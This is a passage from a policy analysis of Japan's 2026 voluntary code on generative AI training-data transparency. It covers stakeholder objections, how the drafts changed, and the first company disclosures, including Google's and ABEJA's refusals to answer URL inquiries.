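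Several proposals would have made the code easier for individuals to use:

- a standard inquiry form that a person can submit without help
- a ceiling on fees, with reductions or exemptions for individual creators
- a deadline for answers
- a yes-or-no inquiry for performers, and a third party that could check training data without a lawsuit
- an explicit statement, for AI systems designed to imitate a particular style, of whether the rights holder agreed

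One commenter rejected the pledge under Principle 3 not to use an answer in legal proceedings, asking why someone who learned from an answer that a company had trained on pirated copies or leaked material should be unable to use it in court. Another asked why the injured party had to make an inquiry, and wanted companies to disclose their data by default.

### Users' reactions after adoption

Amber V (2026), in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data*, described how Japanese users were responding a week after adoption. Many were glad to see an effort to prevent infringement, but some doubted that companies, especially large foreign ones, would comply without legal enforcement or penalties. The article's subheading calls the Japanese public "skeptical", while its text calls reactions varied. It quotes no users and cites no survey, so it is better evidence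 that some users had this doubt than that most did. CODA had raised the same doubt with the panel in April.

### Why a freelance artist may gain less than a publisher

Suppose an illustrator who posts on a social network finds AI images very close to one of her drawings. Under Principle 2, she has to show that she is in legal proceedings or preparing them. A large publisher has lawyers to handle this and can spread the cost over many works, but the illustrator may have to pay for advice before she knows whether she has a case worth bringing. One commenter in the consultation similarly said that rights holders need the information before they reach formal proceedings.

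The illustrator also has to know which web address to ask about. A publisher can name its own website, and a "yes" would be informative because the site carries mostly the publisher's own material. If it has staff who track piracy, it can also ask about sites that copy its comics. If the illustrator asks about the social network, a "yes" would tell her little about her own drawing. If the company took the drawing from a site that reposted it, she would have to find that site herself. If she has deleted her account to avoid training, she may no longer have a record of the original page.

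A fee that a publisher would hardly notice could deter an individual artist. Sharing the cost with other artists might help, but Principle 2 is for rights holders and their lawyers, so an artists' association would probably have to arrange for a lawyer to act for the members concerned.

A publisher has no advantage over an illustrator when a company refuses everyone. Of the companies that filed on the first day, 26 October, Google and the Japanese AI company ABEJA declined to answer inquiries under Principles 2 and 3, according to 春夏冬. SB Intuitions, another Japanese developer, said it would answer within the limits it considers reasonable, and provides an online form. ABEJA pointed out that some of its training datasets are public and told people to search them themselves. An illustrator could do that without a lawyer or a pledge, if she knows how to search a dataset and her work is in one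 of the public ones.

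## The case made by AI developers and the software industry, in Japan and abroad

ABEJA argued against URL inquiries six months before filing opened in October, when it declined to answer them. On 23 April 2026 its lawyer, Furukawa, presented the joint opinion of eleven Japanese AI start-ups to the expert panel. The electronics industry association JEITA spoke at the same hearing, and the software industry group BSA and the Japan Intellectual Property Association (JIPA) had spoken two days earlier. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, and JAIPA, which represents internet providers, sent written comments in the consultation that ended in January.

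AI developers and software industry groups were all commenting on drafts of the code. The latest statement, from BSA, dates from 20 August, five days before adoption. Most accepted the code's aims but thought it covered too many systems, would cost too much, and would reveal business secrets without telling rights holders anything useful.

### Chatbots, factory data and other low-risk systems

The December draft covered anyone who offered the public a service built on generative AI. In their joint opinion of 23 January, the start-ups gave the example of a company that puts a chatbot on its website. Even if its business had nothing to do with AI, the company would have to publish an account of the AI behind it. When a panel member asked how heavy the burden would be, Furukawa said it would fall first on the start-ups' customers. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, Furukawa gave the example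 of an online shop for health food or cosmetics, which would need a detailed page about AI and would probably ask its supplier what to write.

The start-ups wanted the code to exempt providers entirely, along with research institutions and anyone who offers a model free of charge. The last exemption looks too generous, since a free image generator can imitate an illustrator just as well as a paid generator can.

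The Japan Association of New Economy made a more specific complaint about providers. Many of them use another company's model through an API, a connection between two pieces of software, and know only what the developer tells them about its training data. The association's full comments also mention an advertiser that opens a temporary website where visitors upload a photo of their face and get an AI picture back. Asking that advertiser for a yearly review makes little sense. The association wanted providers to describe what they control, such as how they choose a model and who supervises it, and to refer to the developer's page for the rest. This division is sensible, because a provider's guess about another company's training data would not help an artist.

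JEITA spoke for manufacturers and system builders. In its example of how a typical business system develops, a company adapts another firm's language model with its own data for internal use, then adds a client's data, with permission, to build a system for that client. JEITA assumed that the draft did not cover these two stages. But the code would apply if the company then turned the system into a service for many clients, even though most of the added data still came with permission. JEITA made the same point about "physical AI", which controls machines, because its training data consist largely of industrial know-how that companies do not circulate and that others can obtain only by agreement.

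This is a good argument about the data the company adds. It is weaker for the system as a whole, because the underlying language model may have been trained on millions of web pages, and JEITA acknowledged that companies sometimes add public information too.

Jun Okada, a panel member, suggested that a company training only on licensed or in-house data could use the code to advertise that its service carries little copyright risk. JEITA replied that even a low-risk company would have to check its disclosure for trade secrets and set up a way of handling inquiries. Companies that want to advertise their good practice can already do so under the government's AI guidelines for business. A second JEITA speaker added that Principle 1 covers decisions inside the company, so some members might have to rewrite their internal rules.

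Okada's suggestion deserved a better answer. A company that trains only on its clients' data can describe that data in a few lines, and corporate buyers would have a reason to read them. One commenter in the consultation hoped that buyers would use the disclosures to vet AI suppliers. Voluntary statements are less useful for this because each company decides what to include, which makes them hard to compare.

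On 21 April Okumura, another panel member, asked the newspaper association and CODA, which both represent rights holders, whether services for a small, closed group should have lighter duties. The newspaper association said it would depend on what the service did with articles. CODA said it lacked the staff and money to pursue everyone and would concentrate on companies whose services greatly affect copyright owners, according to the Cabinet Office minutes.

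JIPA's senior managing director, 上野 (2026), proposed in *生成AIプリンシプル・コード案に対するJIPA意見概要* that the government begin with Principle 1, for developers only, and extend the code in stages. JIPA's staff presented the opinion because its members, which include both content and AI companies, disagreed. That makes JIPA's support for a limited Principle 1 more significant than its cautious wording suggests.

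### What it would cost a small firm

The start-ups argued that to say whether a page was in its training data, a company would need to store what it had downloaded along with the addresses, since a page's content can change. They said that storing a few tens of terabytes in the cloud can cost several hundred thousand yen a month, and that the data for a large model can take up far more space. This was the only cost figure in the Japanese industry bodies' published comments.

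Staff time may matter more, because Principle 2 requires a company to decide whether the person asking is a rights holder preparing a case. Furukawa told the panel that start-ups often employ nobody with legal training. Tamura, a panel member, asked whether they could turn away only people who were clearly not rights holders. Furukawa thought not, because a conscientious company would ask for some evidence and then have to assess it, and accepting one person as the owner of a work may mean rejecting another.

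Tamura's approach would suit most inquiries better than Furukawa acknowledged. Answering an inquiry does not settle who owns the work, and a wrong guess about the inquirer would rarely do much damage. Someone still has to read each inquiry, including those the company rejects.

JAIPA's members have experience with large numbers of legal requests because Japanese law lets people harmed online ask internet providers to identify whoever posted the material. In JAIPA's consultation opinion (2026), its AI working group described agents who tell clients they can easily win money or have posts deleted, then send providers large numbers of near-identical requests. The group said this regularly overwhelms providers' legal and support departments, even though many requests only involve checking a log. It expected the same to happen to AI companies, because copyright arises without registration and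 can cover even a 17-syllable haiku, so almost anyone can claim to be a rights holder.

The group described three kinds of abuse:

- A person poses as a rights holder to find out whose model a provider uses, then sells the information to that developer's competitors.
- A developer gets someone to make inquiries in order to learn how a rival's system works.
- A well-funded developer has several people send repeated inquiries to a start-up and its customers, until the start-up is spending its money on legal defence instead of research.

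The first is possible, since the Cabinet Office, in its draft of 18 August, asks a provider that cannot answer to name the model's developer. The second is less convincing, because an inquirer asks about a web address and has no right to technical details. Fees and limits on requests would help against the third. An AI company also has more freedom than an internet provider facing a request under the law, because the code is voluntary. The newspaper association replies that inquiries cost rights holders money too, which is reasonable for honest inquirers but does not address the people JAIPA had in mind.

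The industry bodies disagreed about how many inquiries to expect. The start-ups and JAIPA feared a flood, while the Japan Association of New Economy thought the conditions were so demanding that few rights holders would use Principle 2, leaving companies to pay for a service that hardly anyone needed. JIPA doubted that the companies would answer at all, since a company facing a lawsuit has no reason to volunteer information against itself. These predictions could all come true for different companies. For example, a popular image generator may get thousands of inquiries, while a maker of accounting software may get none.

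### Technical details that do not help artists

Principle 1 calls for disclosure of a model's architecture, the basic design of its network. The government's sample answer is "Transformer-based", which describes most current language models. Furukawa asked how many members of the public could say how a Transformer differs from an LSTM, an older design, and what they would learn about copyright from either. The start-ups had concluded that the public would learn nothing from the disclosure. They added in ABEJA's written summary for the hearing that disclosure should not serve merely to satisfy curiosity.

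The Japan Association of New Economy made the same point in terms of creators' interests. In its view, rights holders want to know whether a company used their work and want the company to prevent infringing output, and knowing the architecture helps with neither. The association suggested that companies instead explain how they govern and monitor their AI.

They are right about architecture, since an illustrator cannot tell from the word "Transformer" whether a model learned from her drawings. Book publishers told the panel that openness about technology as well as data would help the public trust AI, but they did not explain how disclosing a network's design would do this. However, the association's argument also supports URL inquiries. If rights holders mainly want to know whether a company used their work, a URL inquiry comes much closer to telling them than anything in Principle 1, yet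 the association wanted to leave such questions to the courts.

The start-ups also called architecture a trade secret, which is hard to reconcile with calling it useless. Their written opinion, however, limits the trade-secret claim to fields such as small language models and video generation, where designs still differ enough to be valuable. Even there, a label as broad as "Transformer-based" reveals little, and a company would give away a secret only by going into much more detail than the sample answer does.

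### Secrets that disclosure could reveal

The start-ups also objected to publishing the names of crawlers, because a website's owner could then see which company had collected what and might tell others. They considered this a serious problem for Japanese companies. These companies often build specialised systems from a small amount of carefully chosen data, so the list of websites they use is a large part of their expertise.

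On 21 April Ueno, a panel member, pointed out that search engines already publish the names of many of their crawlers, so website owners can see what those crawlers collect. He asked whether this had caused the same problem with trade secrets. BSA gave no clear answer, saying it was still asking its members what they could disclose. The newspaper association had already told the panel that newspapers need the names to set up robots.txt and gather evidence. The start-ups wanted to remove the item on robots.txt as well, arguing that the file exists to manage the load on servers and that foreign competitors ignore it. If both requests were granted, a newspaper could not tell who was visiting its website and would have no promise that the visitor would respect a refusal.

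JAIPA was more concerned about business relationships. It said that if providers disclose whose models they use, other developers will know which customers to approach, as already happens with business software and IT infrastructure. The Japan Association of New Economy added that some services combine several models and swap them often, and that the combination is a competitive advantage. Both concerns are plausible, but the government's sample explanation lets a company withhold the name of a firm that licensed it a model, so they are a stronger argument for clearer exceptions than for abandoning disclosure.

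BSA described the most specific danger in its comments of 26 January. Security companies train web filters on many addresses, including ones attackers use. If an attacker asked whether an address was in the training data and the company said yes, the attacker would know that the defenders had found it and could move to another. BSA wanted security systems exempted from such questions, and wanted a court order or similar requirement before anyone could access those systems' training data. The argument is strong for security products but hardly applies to a company that trains an image generator on art websites.

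The panel tried to get a list of the items that companies could not disclose. On 21 April Jun Okada asked JIPA which items helped transparency and which did not, and Okumura asked whether even the government's sample answers would reveal trade secrets. JIPA named architecture and design specifications as likely secrets, but said its members had not agreed on a full list. Its representative said the sample explanation, about a confidential contract, was too easy because anyone would accept it, and that companies needed examples of less clear-cut cases. Okada's request for specifics was reasonable. One commenter in the consultation had said that most items were manageable at the level of detail in the samples, and without a list from JIPA it is hard to know how many companies would disagree.

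### The photocopier and its user

ABEJA ended its presentation with the question of who is responsible for infringing output. Furukawa believed most of it comes from users who ask for a particular existing character. Furukawa said that when someone photocopies a picture, nobody expects the photocopier's manufacturer to add safeguards or publish information for copyright owners, because the person making the copy is at fault, and that the same goes for the copy function on a computer. Furukawa saw no reason to treat a generative AI system differently when people use it in the same way.

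The book publishers had rejected this idea earlier that morning, saying that excusing AI as a mere tool did not fit how people really use it.

The comparison with a photocopier works best when a user uploads a picture and asks for something like it, because the user supplies the original. It works badly when the user types a few words and supplies no original. An image generator that draws Doraemon from a description must have learned what the character looks like during training. When a prompt unrelated to any particular work produces a close copy, as CODA reported in May, the user may not even know that an original exists. This does not by itself make the developer liable, but it is a good reason to ask what the model was trained on.

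BSA took a similar view of responsibility in its slides for the April hearing, stating that intellectual property risks often come from what users do and calling for clear rules on users' responsibility and better education. It also argued that any one web page has very little effect on what a model produces. Tamura agreed that the law should focus on output but thought BSA was understating the contribution of the training data. He said each picture may matter little, but a model trained on many pictures labelled "Doraemon" depends heavily on them as a group.

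The panel's chair, Watanabe, said that if the law dealt only with output, companies might have to restrict output so tightly that their systems became less useful. BSA answered by listing what matters in an infringement case, such as how similar the two works are, who generated the new one and why. It did not say how a company could prevent infringing output without restricting what users can make. BSA also said that many developers already filter output. This suggests that they accept more responsibility than a photocopier manufacturer does.

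Furukawa also argued that because Article 30-4 restricts copyright at the training stage, a novel deserves no more protection there than readings from a fixed camera, and that asking for special disclosure about novels would be unbalanced. The argument holds only for training that the article permits, and a novelist can still argue that a particular use falls outside its limits.

### How voluntary the code would be

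Several of the bodies doubted that a company could really refuse to follow the code. The draft provided for a public list of companies that accept the code and suggested that the government might offer them incentives in its programmes. JEITA and BSA thought this could turn a voluntary code into an obligation in practice. The Japan Association of New Economy pointed out that Glass Lewis, an American firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, has begun to include AI governance in its guidelines. The association argued that a company with a good reason for secrecy would still suffer if investors treated a missing disclosure as a sign of dishonesty.

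Tamura suggested that the government could count companies as following the code if they gave a reasonable explanation for what they left out. That would protect companies with good reasons for omitting information, but someone would have to judge the explanations, and the secretariat does not do this.

The industry was divided over incentives to comply. The start-ups opposed them because small firms, which are least able to afford compliance, would be at a disadvantage when applying for government support. BSA warned that favouring compliant companies in public procurement might breach Japan's international trade commitments. The Japan Association of New Economy asked for procurement advantages and a certification mark, so that smaller companies would benefit from complying. It also suggested lighter disclosure for companies that use synthetic data or carefully sourced datasets. The newspaper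 association, an unexpected ally, also wanted incentives.

### Foreign companies and the Business Software Alliance

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta appear to have published no statements of their own on the code. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services belong to BSA, so its comments are the closest guide to their positions, although members may not agree with every point. Anthropic, Meta and Google are not members. BSA told the panel that none of its members relies on advertising for income, which may be why Google and Meta do not belong.

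The Japanese developers NTT, Preferred Networks and Sakana AI did not sign the start-ups' joint opinion. JEITA did not attribute any of its arguments to particular members, so its presentation does not show any one company's position.

BSA is also the only one of these bodies with published comments on both the first and revised drafts. Its position softened on scope and secrecy but not on URL inquiries.

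| Issue | BSA in January and April | BSA on 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | The text should state clearly that it is a non-binding guideline | Welcomed a clarification to that effect |
| Trade secrets and security | Disclosure should cover only general, non-confidential information | Welcomed the statement that the code does not force companies to disclose such information |
| Scope | Narrow it according to risk | Welcomed a much narrower scope, but asked for a wider exemption for chatbots |
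| Wording on infringement in Principle 1 | Delete it or state that it does not apply to lawful training | Still wanted a change |
| Principles 2 and 3 | Delete both | Still wanted both deleted |
| Link to public procurement | Avoid it | Not raised |
| Yearly review of the intellectual property policy | Not raised | Review every five years instead |

BSA no longer mentioned procurement in August because the revised draft did not contain the passage on incentives. BSA also dropped its separate section on educating users.

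The disputed sentence in Principle 1 tells companies not to infringe intellectual property rights when they use data, including for training. BSA (2026) feared that readers would take this to mean that lawful training infringes copyright. It proposed removing the reference to training or stating that the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance still applies. The start-ups did not object to the principle but wanted the sentence deleted as redundant. The start-ups' reading is more natural, since training that the law permits does not infringe copyright. A short reference to Article 30-4 would settle the matter with little harm to rights holders.

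The revised draft exempts certain systems that a company offers only to its own customers. BSA asked the government to extend this exemption to systems that also serve prospective customers and similar groups. It pointed out that a city hall's chatbot also serves people who are thinking of moving to the city, and a hospital's also serves patients' families.

On URL inquiries, BSA argued that Principles 2 and 3 would encourage baseless lawsuits and weaken developers' defence before anyone had checked whether the claim against them was valid. It said the principles would also bypass existing court procedures for obtaining evidence. BSA found the revised draft unclear about the "necessary grounds" a company must give when it calls an answer technically impossible. That is a fair complaint, and the lack of clarity also affects rights holders, who cannot tell whether a company's explanation is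 valid.

BSA also cited a California bill, AB 412, which would have required developers to tell copyright owners on request which of their works had been used for training. According to BSA, the legislature dropped the bill because nobody had analysed its economic effects, and Japan should likewise take more time. The comparison has limited force because the bill would have created a legal duty to identify works, whereas developers join the code voluntarily, are asked only about web addresses, and may decline to answer. BSA's request for an economic analysis is still reasonable, since neither the industry nor the rights holders had produced one.

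The proposal to review intellectual property policies only every five years is hard to defend. BSA itself had argued in January that published information soon goes out of date because AI changes so fast.

In April BSA warned that companies would train their models wherever the law is most predictable, probably in the United States or China, and would use less Japanese data. But a developer that moved its training abroad would still come under the code unless it also stopped serving Japanese users. BSA had said in January that some developers might become less willing to offer their models in Japan, but it named no company that planned to leave.

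## How the objections changed the final text

AI companies did not get Principles 2 and 3 removed, but their objections changed much of the rest of the code. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the secretariat exempted more systems, added several reassurances for companies, and dropped a passage about rewarding those that comply. Rights holders also won a few changes, including the removal of an exception for open-source software.

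The table compares the Cabinet Office's December draft with the adopted text. Some of the requests came from commenters in the public consultation, whom the government did not name.

| Change | Who had asked for it | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors that do one part of the work are generally exempt | Unclear; BSA welcomed it | Data collectors and system builders |
| Researchers who offer nothing to the public are exempt | The start-ups, who wanted all research institutions exempted | Researchers, slightly |
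| A system built on a client's own data may also serve its group companies and customers | Commenters | Companies with in-house systems, and their suppliers |
| A company that adapts a model for one industry answers only for what it adds | A commenter, who attached a condition | Suppliers of specialised AI |
| Industry systems very unlikely to produce infringing output are exempt | JEITA; BSA also wanted a scope based on risk | Manufacturers |
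| The text states that the code is not legally binding | BSA | Companies |
| Each principle states that it compels no trade secrets or security information | BSA and commenters | Companies |
| A reasoned claim of technical impossibility counts as an explanation | A commenter, who wanted heavy workloads accepted too | Companies |
| People should not criticise a company at once just for leaving out some items | Commenters worried about reputations | Companies |
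| Companies need not describe a model's reasoning process or parameter settings | A commenter | Developers |
| The overview of training data includes material for retrieval-augmented generation | The newspaper association | Newspapers and broadcasters |
| Principle 2 covers only disputes over creative works and related programs | The secretariat's own clarification | Companies |
| The reference to the EU's AI Act is gone | Commenters who compared the code with EU law | Companies, slightly |
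| The open-source exception is gone | Both sides questioned it | Mainly rights holders |
| The passage on government incentives is gone | The start-ups; BSA objected to a link with procurement | Companies that stay outside the code |

### Systems the code no longer covers

The December draft already exempted a system built with one company's own data and used only by that company. According to the Cabinet Office summary of the consultation, commenters asked whether the exemption covered group companies and chatbots with an identifiable set of users. The final text extends it to corporate groups, associations and a "limited circle" of people the data's owner chooses, such as its customers.

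The new wording is stricter about the data, however. The system must be specialised using the client's data alone, and in the code's example it must also generate content only from that data. This is hard to apply to a chatbot that runs on a general language model, because the model's ability to write comes from training on other people's text. The secretariat presumably means that the chatbot should take its answers from the client's documents, but that isn't in the code.

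The exemption for researchers changes little, because the December definitions already covered only developers that had offered their systems to the public. The code still covers a university laboratory that puts a model online for anyone to download. Rights holders lose some information under the exemption for contractors, because a firm that collects web pages for a developer no longer has to publish anything itself. But a developer that follows Principle 1 still has to name the third-party crawlers it relied on.

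A bigger gap concerns companies that adapt a general model for a whole industry. One commenter had proposed that such a company should disclose only its own additions if the original developer already had disclosures and a contact point in line with the code. The government adopted the limit on disclosure but left out the condition. The final text is written as if the original developer will follow the code. If that developer has not accepted the code, an artist can learn what the second company added but nothing about the general model, which was probably trained on far more data. Restoring the condition would close the gap with little added burden for companies whose suppliers comply.

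### Questions about the exemptions on 18 August

The Cabinet Office minutes of the panel's meeting a week before adoption show that Jun Okada thought the wider exemptions would reassure AI companies but found their logic hard to follow. Since "the public" includes any large specified group, a "limited circle" ought to mean a small one. Yet the code's example of an exempt service is a chatbot that a company offers to all its customers, however many it has. Okada could not tell whether the secretariat was interpreting "the public" or making a separate exception as a matter of policy.

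Ueno asked why the exemption for low-risk industry systems left out general services that also hardly ever produce infringing output. The secretariat kept the exemption limited to industry systems, as it did when Tamura raised the point later in the meeting, and added that it had based its examples on needs that companies reported. Its worry about a wider exemption is reasonable, since any company can say that its filters work well and nobody checks the claim, but the same is true of companies serving one industry.

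Takenaka was much happier with the new draft, saying it resolved the main concerns of JEITA and JIPA about scope and trade secrets. Takenaka had repeatedly asked the government to exclude data for AI that controls machines.

Jun Okada expected companies to send many questions about the exemptions and suggested publishing the useful answers as an FAQ. The secretariat agreed. The adopted text keeps the phrase "limited circle" without defining it, so his question about its meaning was left to the FAQ.

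### What counts as an explanation

In January the Japan Association of New Economy complained that companies could not tell what a valid explanation should contain, and asked for collections of good examples. Another commenter wanted the government to accept both technical limits and an excessive workload as valid reasons. Under the final text, only technical limits count as a valid reason, and only with the necessary grounds.

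In August the secretariat told a panel member, Shin, that cost alone would hardly be enough. It reasoned that every business has to meet certain social norms, including those on intellectual property, and should cover the expense from what it earns. The secretariat does make an allowance for technology that most firms cannot afford, so a start-up has a better argument if it can show that suitable tools fall into that category than if it merely points to its own budget. Shin asked whether the government hoped that an ecosystem would develop around the code, and the secretariat said that was part of the idea.

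Another member, Yosuke Okada, asked whether a trade secret could serve as the "necessary grounds" for calling an answer technically impossible. The secretariat said no, because these were separate reasons for not answering. It said a company protecting a secret should cite the clause on sensitive information as its reason. Okada thought the wording was open to debate but was satisfied that giving this reason would also count as an explanation.

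Under this reading, trade secrecy is an easier excuse for not disclosing than technical impossibility, because a company can apparently claim it in one sentence. A company that says disclosure is technically impossible has to give grounds, which an outside engineer could dispute.

The protection for company information became narrower on paper. The December draft said the code did not compel companies to disclose their information, "including but not limited to" trade secrets. The Cabinet Office's draft of 18 August protects only "sensitive information", which it defines as trade secrets and information about safety and security. A company can no longer cite this sentence to withhold a fact just because it is embarrassing. The provisional English translation makes the change less clear, because it says that sensitive information *includes* these two kinds. The practical effect is small, because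 a voluntary code cannot compel disclosure.

Okumura, also on the panel, noted that the government's samples contained only one example of an explanation. He wanted several, including some for Principles 2 and 3, and suggested that the secretariat later share good examples from companies' own disclosures. The secretariat said it could not easily add examples immediately but would work on them along with the FAQ.

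### Open-source software, EU law and incentives

Under the December draft, a developer that used open-source software and found some items difficult to disclose could instead state that it had used the software and give details of the licence. One commenter called this a loophole, because a developer could train an open-source model further on its own data and then answer every question about that data by saying the model was open source. Another made the opposite objection, that the exception was too limited to reduce companies' work by much. The secretariat deleted the exception, citing the many doubts from both companies and rights holders.

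Rights holders gain more from the deletion, because a model's licence sets the terms for using it and usually doesn't identify whose work it was trained on. A company that builds on someone else's open model may still be unable to answer a URL inquiry, but it must now explain why, as other companies must.

Removing the reference to EU law was a less important change. The December draft had named the EU's AI Act as a model for the code's measures on transparency and copyright. Some commenters liked the alignment, while others complained that the Japanese draft was stricter than the European rules. The secretariat told the panel that it had removed the reference to avoid misunderstandings, because the Japanese code is not law. The measures stayed. Yosuke Okada expected this to cause trouble, arguing that the discussion of robots.txt came from the EU act and that watermarking was not yet mature.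 The final text adds a hope that companies and others will develop internationally consistent ways of being open about training data.

The deletion of the passage on incentives probably hurts rights holders most. Under the December draft, the government was to assess what companies published and did. The draft also expressed the hope that the government would offer incentives through its own programmes. The final text contains neither provision. The secretariat did not mention this when it presented the main changes on 18 August, although CODA had asked for compliance monitoring and the newspaper association had wanted incentives.

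Without official assessment, companies are answerable mainly to public opinion, and the code now includes a request that the public not immediately criticize a company solely because it has not disclosed some of the items in its overview. This request appears only under Principle 1 and does not protect a company that publishes no overview. It also does not cover refusals to answer URL inquiries, such as those 春夏冬 reported from Google and ABEJA.

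### Smaller changes to the inquiries

The December version of Principle 2 was open to anyone taking legal steps to protect any right or legally protected interest. The secretariat then added a list of creative works, previously found only in Principle 3, to make clear that Principle 2 concerns intellectual property. Someone who suspects that a developer trained on their medical records, for example, now has little or no basis for an inquiry, whereas the December wording gave them a plausible one.

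One change to Principle 3 may help users. The December version required them to promise not to use an answer for a lawsuit, mediation, out-of-court dispute resolution "or other legal procedures". A commenter wanted to abolish the promise. The 18 August draft kept it but mentioned only *starting* a lawsuit or applying for mediation or out-of-court resolution. Under that wording, a user sued by an artist could perhaps use the answer in their defence. The English translation of the final text refers only to "litigation", so it is unclear whether the final text allows this.

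On 18 August Jun Okada shared JIPA's doubt that companies would answer inquiries under Principle 2. The secretariat replied that the AI company will not always be the defendant, and that in some lawsuits abroad companies had agreed to disclose information without being forced to through discovery, the procedure by which parties to a case obtain evidence from each other. The first point is stronger, because a developer risks less by answering when an artist is suing one of its users, though its answer might still lead the artist to sue the developer next. The secretariat said it would consider legislation if experience showed a need.

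### The last week before adoption

The wording changed slightly again between 18 and 25 August. Tamura had asked why Principle 2 defined "program" but no other kind of work, and pointed out that a faulty program might fall outside the definition and still infringe someone's rights. The adopted translation does not include the definition. The footnotes that limit inquiries to web addresses have new wording after Okumura found them unclear, and Principles 2 and 3 now have the same layout, as he had also suggested.

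The December draft included a note that let companies consider their litigation strategy when responding under either Principle 2 or Principle 3. By 18 August the note appeared only under Principle 2. The secretariat confirmed to Okumura that the difference was intentional, because of the pledge that users make under Principle 3. The English translation has the note under both principles, possibly left over from an earlier translation, but the Japanese text is the official one.

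BSA sent its last comments on 20 August, after the panel had approved the draft. None of the wording changes it requested appear in the translation of the adopted code. There is no reference to Article 30-4, the chatbot exemption still covers chatbots that serve customers but not prospective customers, and companies should still review their intellectual property policies every year.

The government did not publish the FAQ with the code on 25 August, and does not appear to have published it since. The National Diet Library's notice of the release lists only the code and the sample disclosures, each in Japanese and English. Companies therefore had little guidance beyond the minutes of a one-hour meeting when deciding whether they were exempt and what to write in an explanation.

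### What each side gained and lost

Yosuke Okada said the August draft was very positive overall and easier for AI companies to comply with than earlier versions. The minutes give no affiliation for Okada, who has the same name as ABEJA's founder. Okada also asked the government not to let the code become an obstacle in public tenders or stock exchange listing reviews. That could still happen in tenders, because deleting the passage on incentives does not stop a ministry from asking bidders whether they have accepted the code.

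The companies gained most from the wider exemptions. The December version already let covered companies decline a principle if they explained why, but exempt companies do not have to explain anything. Most of the other changes in companies' favour are reassurances about a code that was voluntary from the start.

The companies also lost some arguments. The code still covers providers and anyone who gives a model away free. The December draft had left open how to accommodate start-ups, but the final text contains no exemption based on size. A company may take its size into account only when stating how soon it will be ready to handle inquiries. The items on crawler names, training logs and watermarks stayed, although commenters had asked for their removal. Architecture also stayed on the list, although JAIPA had argued that design details are intellectual property in their own right.

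Rights holders kept both kinds of URL inquiry despite heavy opposition, and the final text now states clearly that Principle 1 covers material used for AI search. They got almost none of the additions that would have made companies' answers more useful. Companies do not have to name their datasets, say whether they crawled pirate sites, or try to reduce a work's influence on a model after the work's owner objects. The final text also does not cap fees or set a deadline for replies, so a company can accept all three principles and still charge high fees and reply slowly.

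## What companies have published since filing opened in October 2026

Five companies filed on 26 October 2026, the first day the secretariat accepted notices: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. According to 春夏冬, they were still the only companies on the public list when the secretariat updated it on 27 October. 春夏冬 describes the positions of three of the five, and of those three only SB Intuitions agreed to answer URL inquiries.

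### The list of filers

The list gives each company's name and filing date, and links to its disclosure. Readers have to open the links to find out which principles a company follows, so someone who sees Google on a government list could easily assume that Google answers inquiries. A column showing each company's position on the three principles would prevent this, and the secretariat would only have to copy what the company had written.

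The list also omits companies' contact details, because the Cabinet Office promises on its form not to publish them. An author who wants to reach a company has to rely on whatever contact point it provides on its own site.

The disclosures also come in different formats. Google published a dated PDF, while ABEJA and SB Intuitions use web pages. One commenter in the consultation asked for a comparable, machine-readable format, and the Cabinet Office summary also lists a request for a history of corrections as a safeguard against false statements. The code includes neither, although it expects the overviews to become more standardised over time and asks companies to announce updates. Five disclosures are few enough to read one by one, but a corporate buyer comparing fifty suppliers would need something closer to what the commenters wanted.

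The table lists what is known about each filer. The entry on SB Intuitions' crawlers comes from the company's page *Our Crawlers*, which was already online in April 2026.

| Company | Models and services covered | Crawlers and training data | URL inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | Not reported | Some training datasets are public | Declines, because it does not hold the addresses |
| Google | Its foundation models and generative AI services for the public in Japan | A public list of crawlers; a setting that lets websites refuse uses such as training | Declines, for three reasons |
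| SB Intuitions | The Sarashina3 series and others | Two named crawlers that obey robots.txt | Answers within the limits it considers reasonable |
| Truth-Science | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| By My Side Labs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Truth-Science and By My Side Labs must have published at least an acceptance of the code, because the secretariat checks for one before listing a company. 春夏冬 does not report what any of the five companies wrote about avoiding pirate sites, an item that matters a great deal to broadcasters and anime studios.

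### Google's overview and its refusal

Google's disclosure covers all its foundation models (the large general models its products are built on) and the generative AI services it offers to the public in Japan. It goes through the items in Principle 1. The most useful parts for website owners are probably the list of crawlers and the information on Google-Extended, the setting for refusing uses such as training.

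Google-Extended meets part of what the newspaper association wanted, because it lets a newspaper refuse training without negotiating. It may not solve the association's other problem, which is that some crawlers have a single control for both ordinary search and AI search.

Google declined Principles 2 and 3, writing that disclosure address by address does not reflect "current technical reality". 春夏冬 reports three reasons:

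1. A foundation model is not a database that keeps its training data as it was, and the model does not store the original data or their addresses.
2. Google currently has no mechanism for reliably telling outsiders whether it used a particular address for training.
3. Publishing the information could reveal trade secrets or information related to safety.

The point about databases is true of the finished model, but a URL inquiry is about the data the company used to train it. The lack of a mechanism matters more, and it is unclear whether Google means that one is impossible to build or only that it has not built one. If Google has simply not built one, the code calls for a date by which the mechanism will be ready, and Google gave none, as 春夏冬 points out.

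Google could also rely on a broader provision, which lets a company decline a principle as "inconsistent with technological realities", a phrase very close to Google's own wording. Under the Cabinet Office translation, such a company should also make sufficient efforts to gain the understanding of rights holders and users. None of the three reported reasons addresses what records Google keeps of its crawling or why it could not search them, which is what a newspaper or an illustrator would most want to know.

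Trade secrecy is the easiest of Google's reasons to defend under the code, since the secretariat told the panel in August that it counts as an explanation. But it is a less convincing reason for refusing every inquiry. Google already publishes the names of its crawlers, and a newspaper that runs its own website can look for those names in its server logs. Confirming to that newspaper that Google had crawled its site would reveal very little. Confirming that a page came from a licensed dataset might reveal more, but Google could refuse those inquiries and answer the others.

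### ABEJA's missing addresses

ABEJA declined both principles, saying it does not hold the addresses that crawlers visited to build its training datasets. It added that some of the datasets are public and told people to look through them as needed.

ABEJA's reason is more precise than Google's because it concerns ABEJA's own records. It also fits the start-ups' warning that companies would have to pay to store addresses along with the pages. If ABEJA really has no addresses, accepting Principles 2 and 3 would not have helped rights holders much, since under the code, a company that accepts them only has to consult information it can easily access.

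ABEJA could still have offered more. A company without a list of addresses may know who supplied its datasets, and if it named the suppliers, authors could ask them. ABEJA's answer gives authors nowhere to look for information about the datasets it has not made public.

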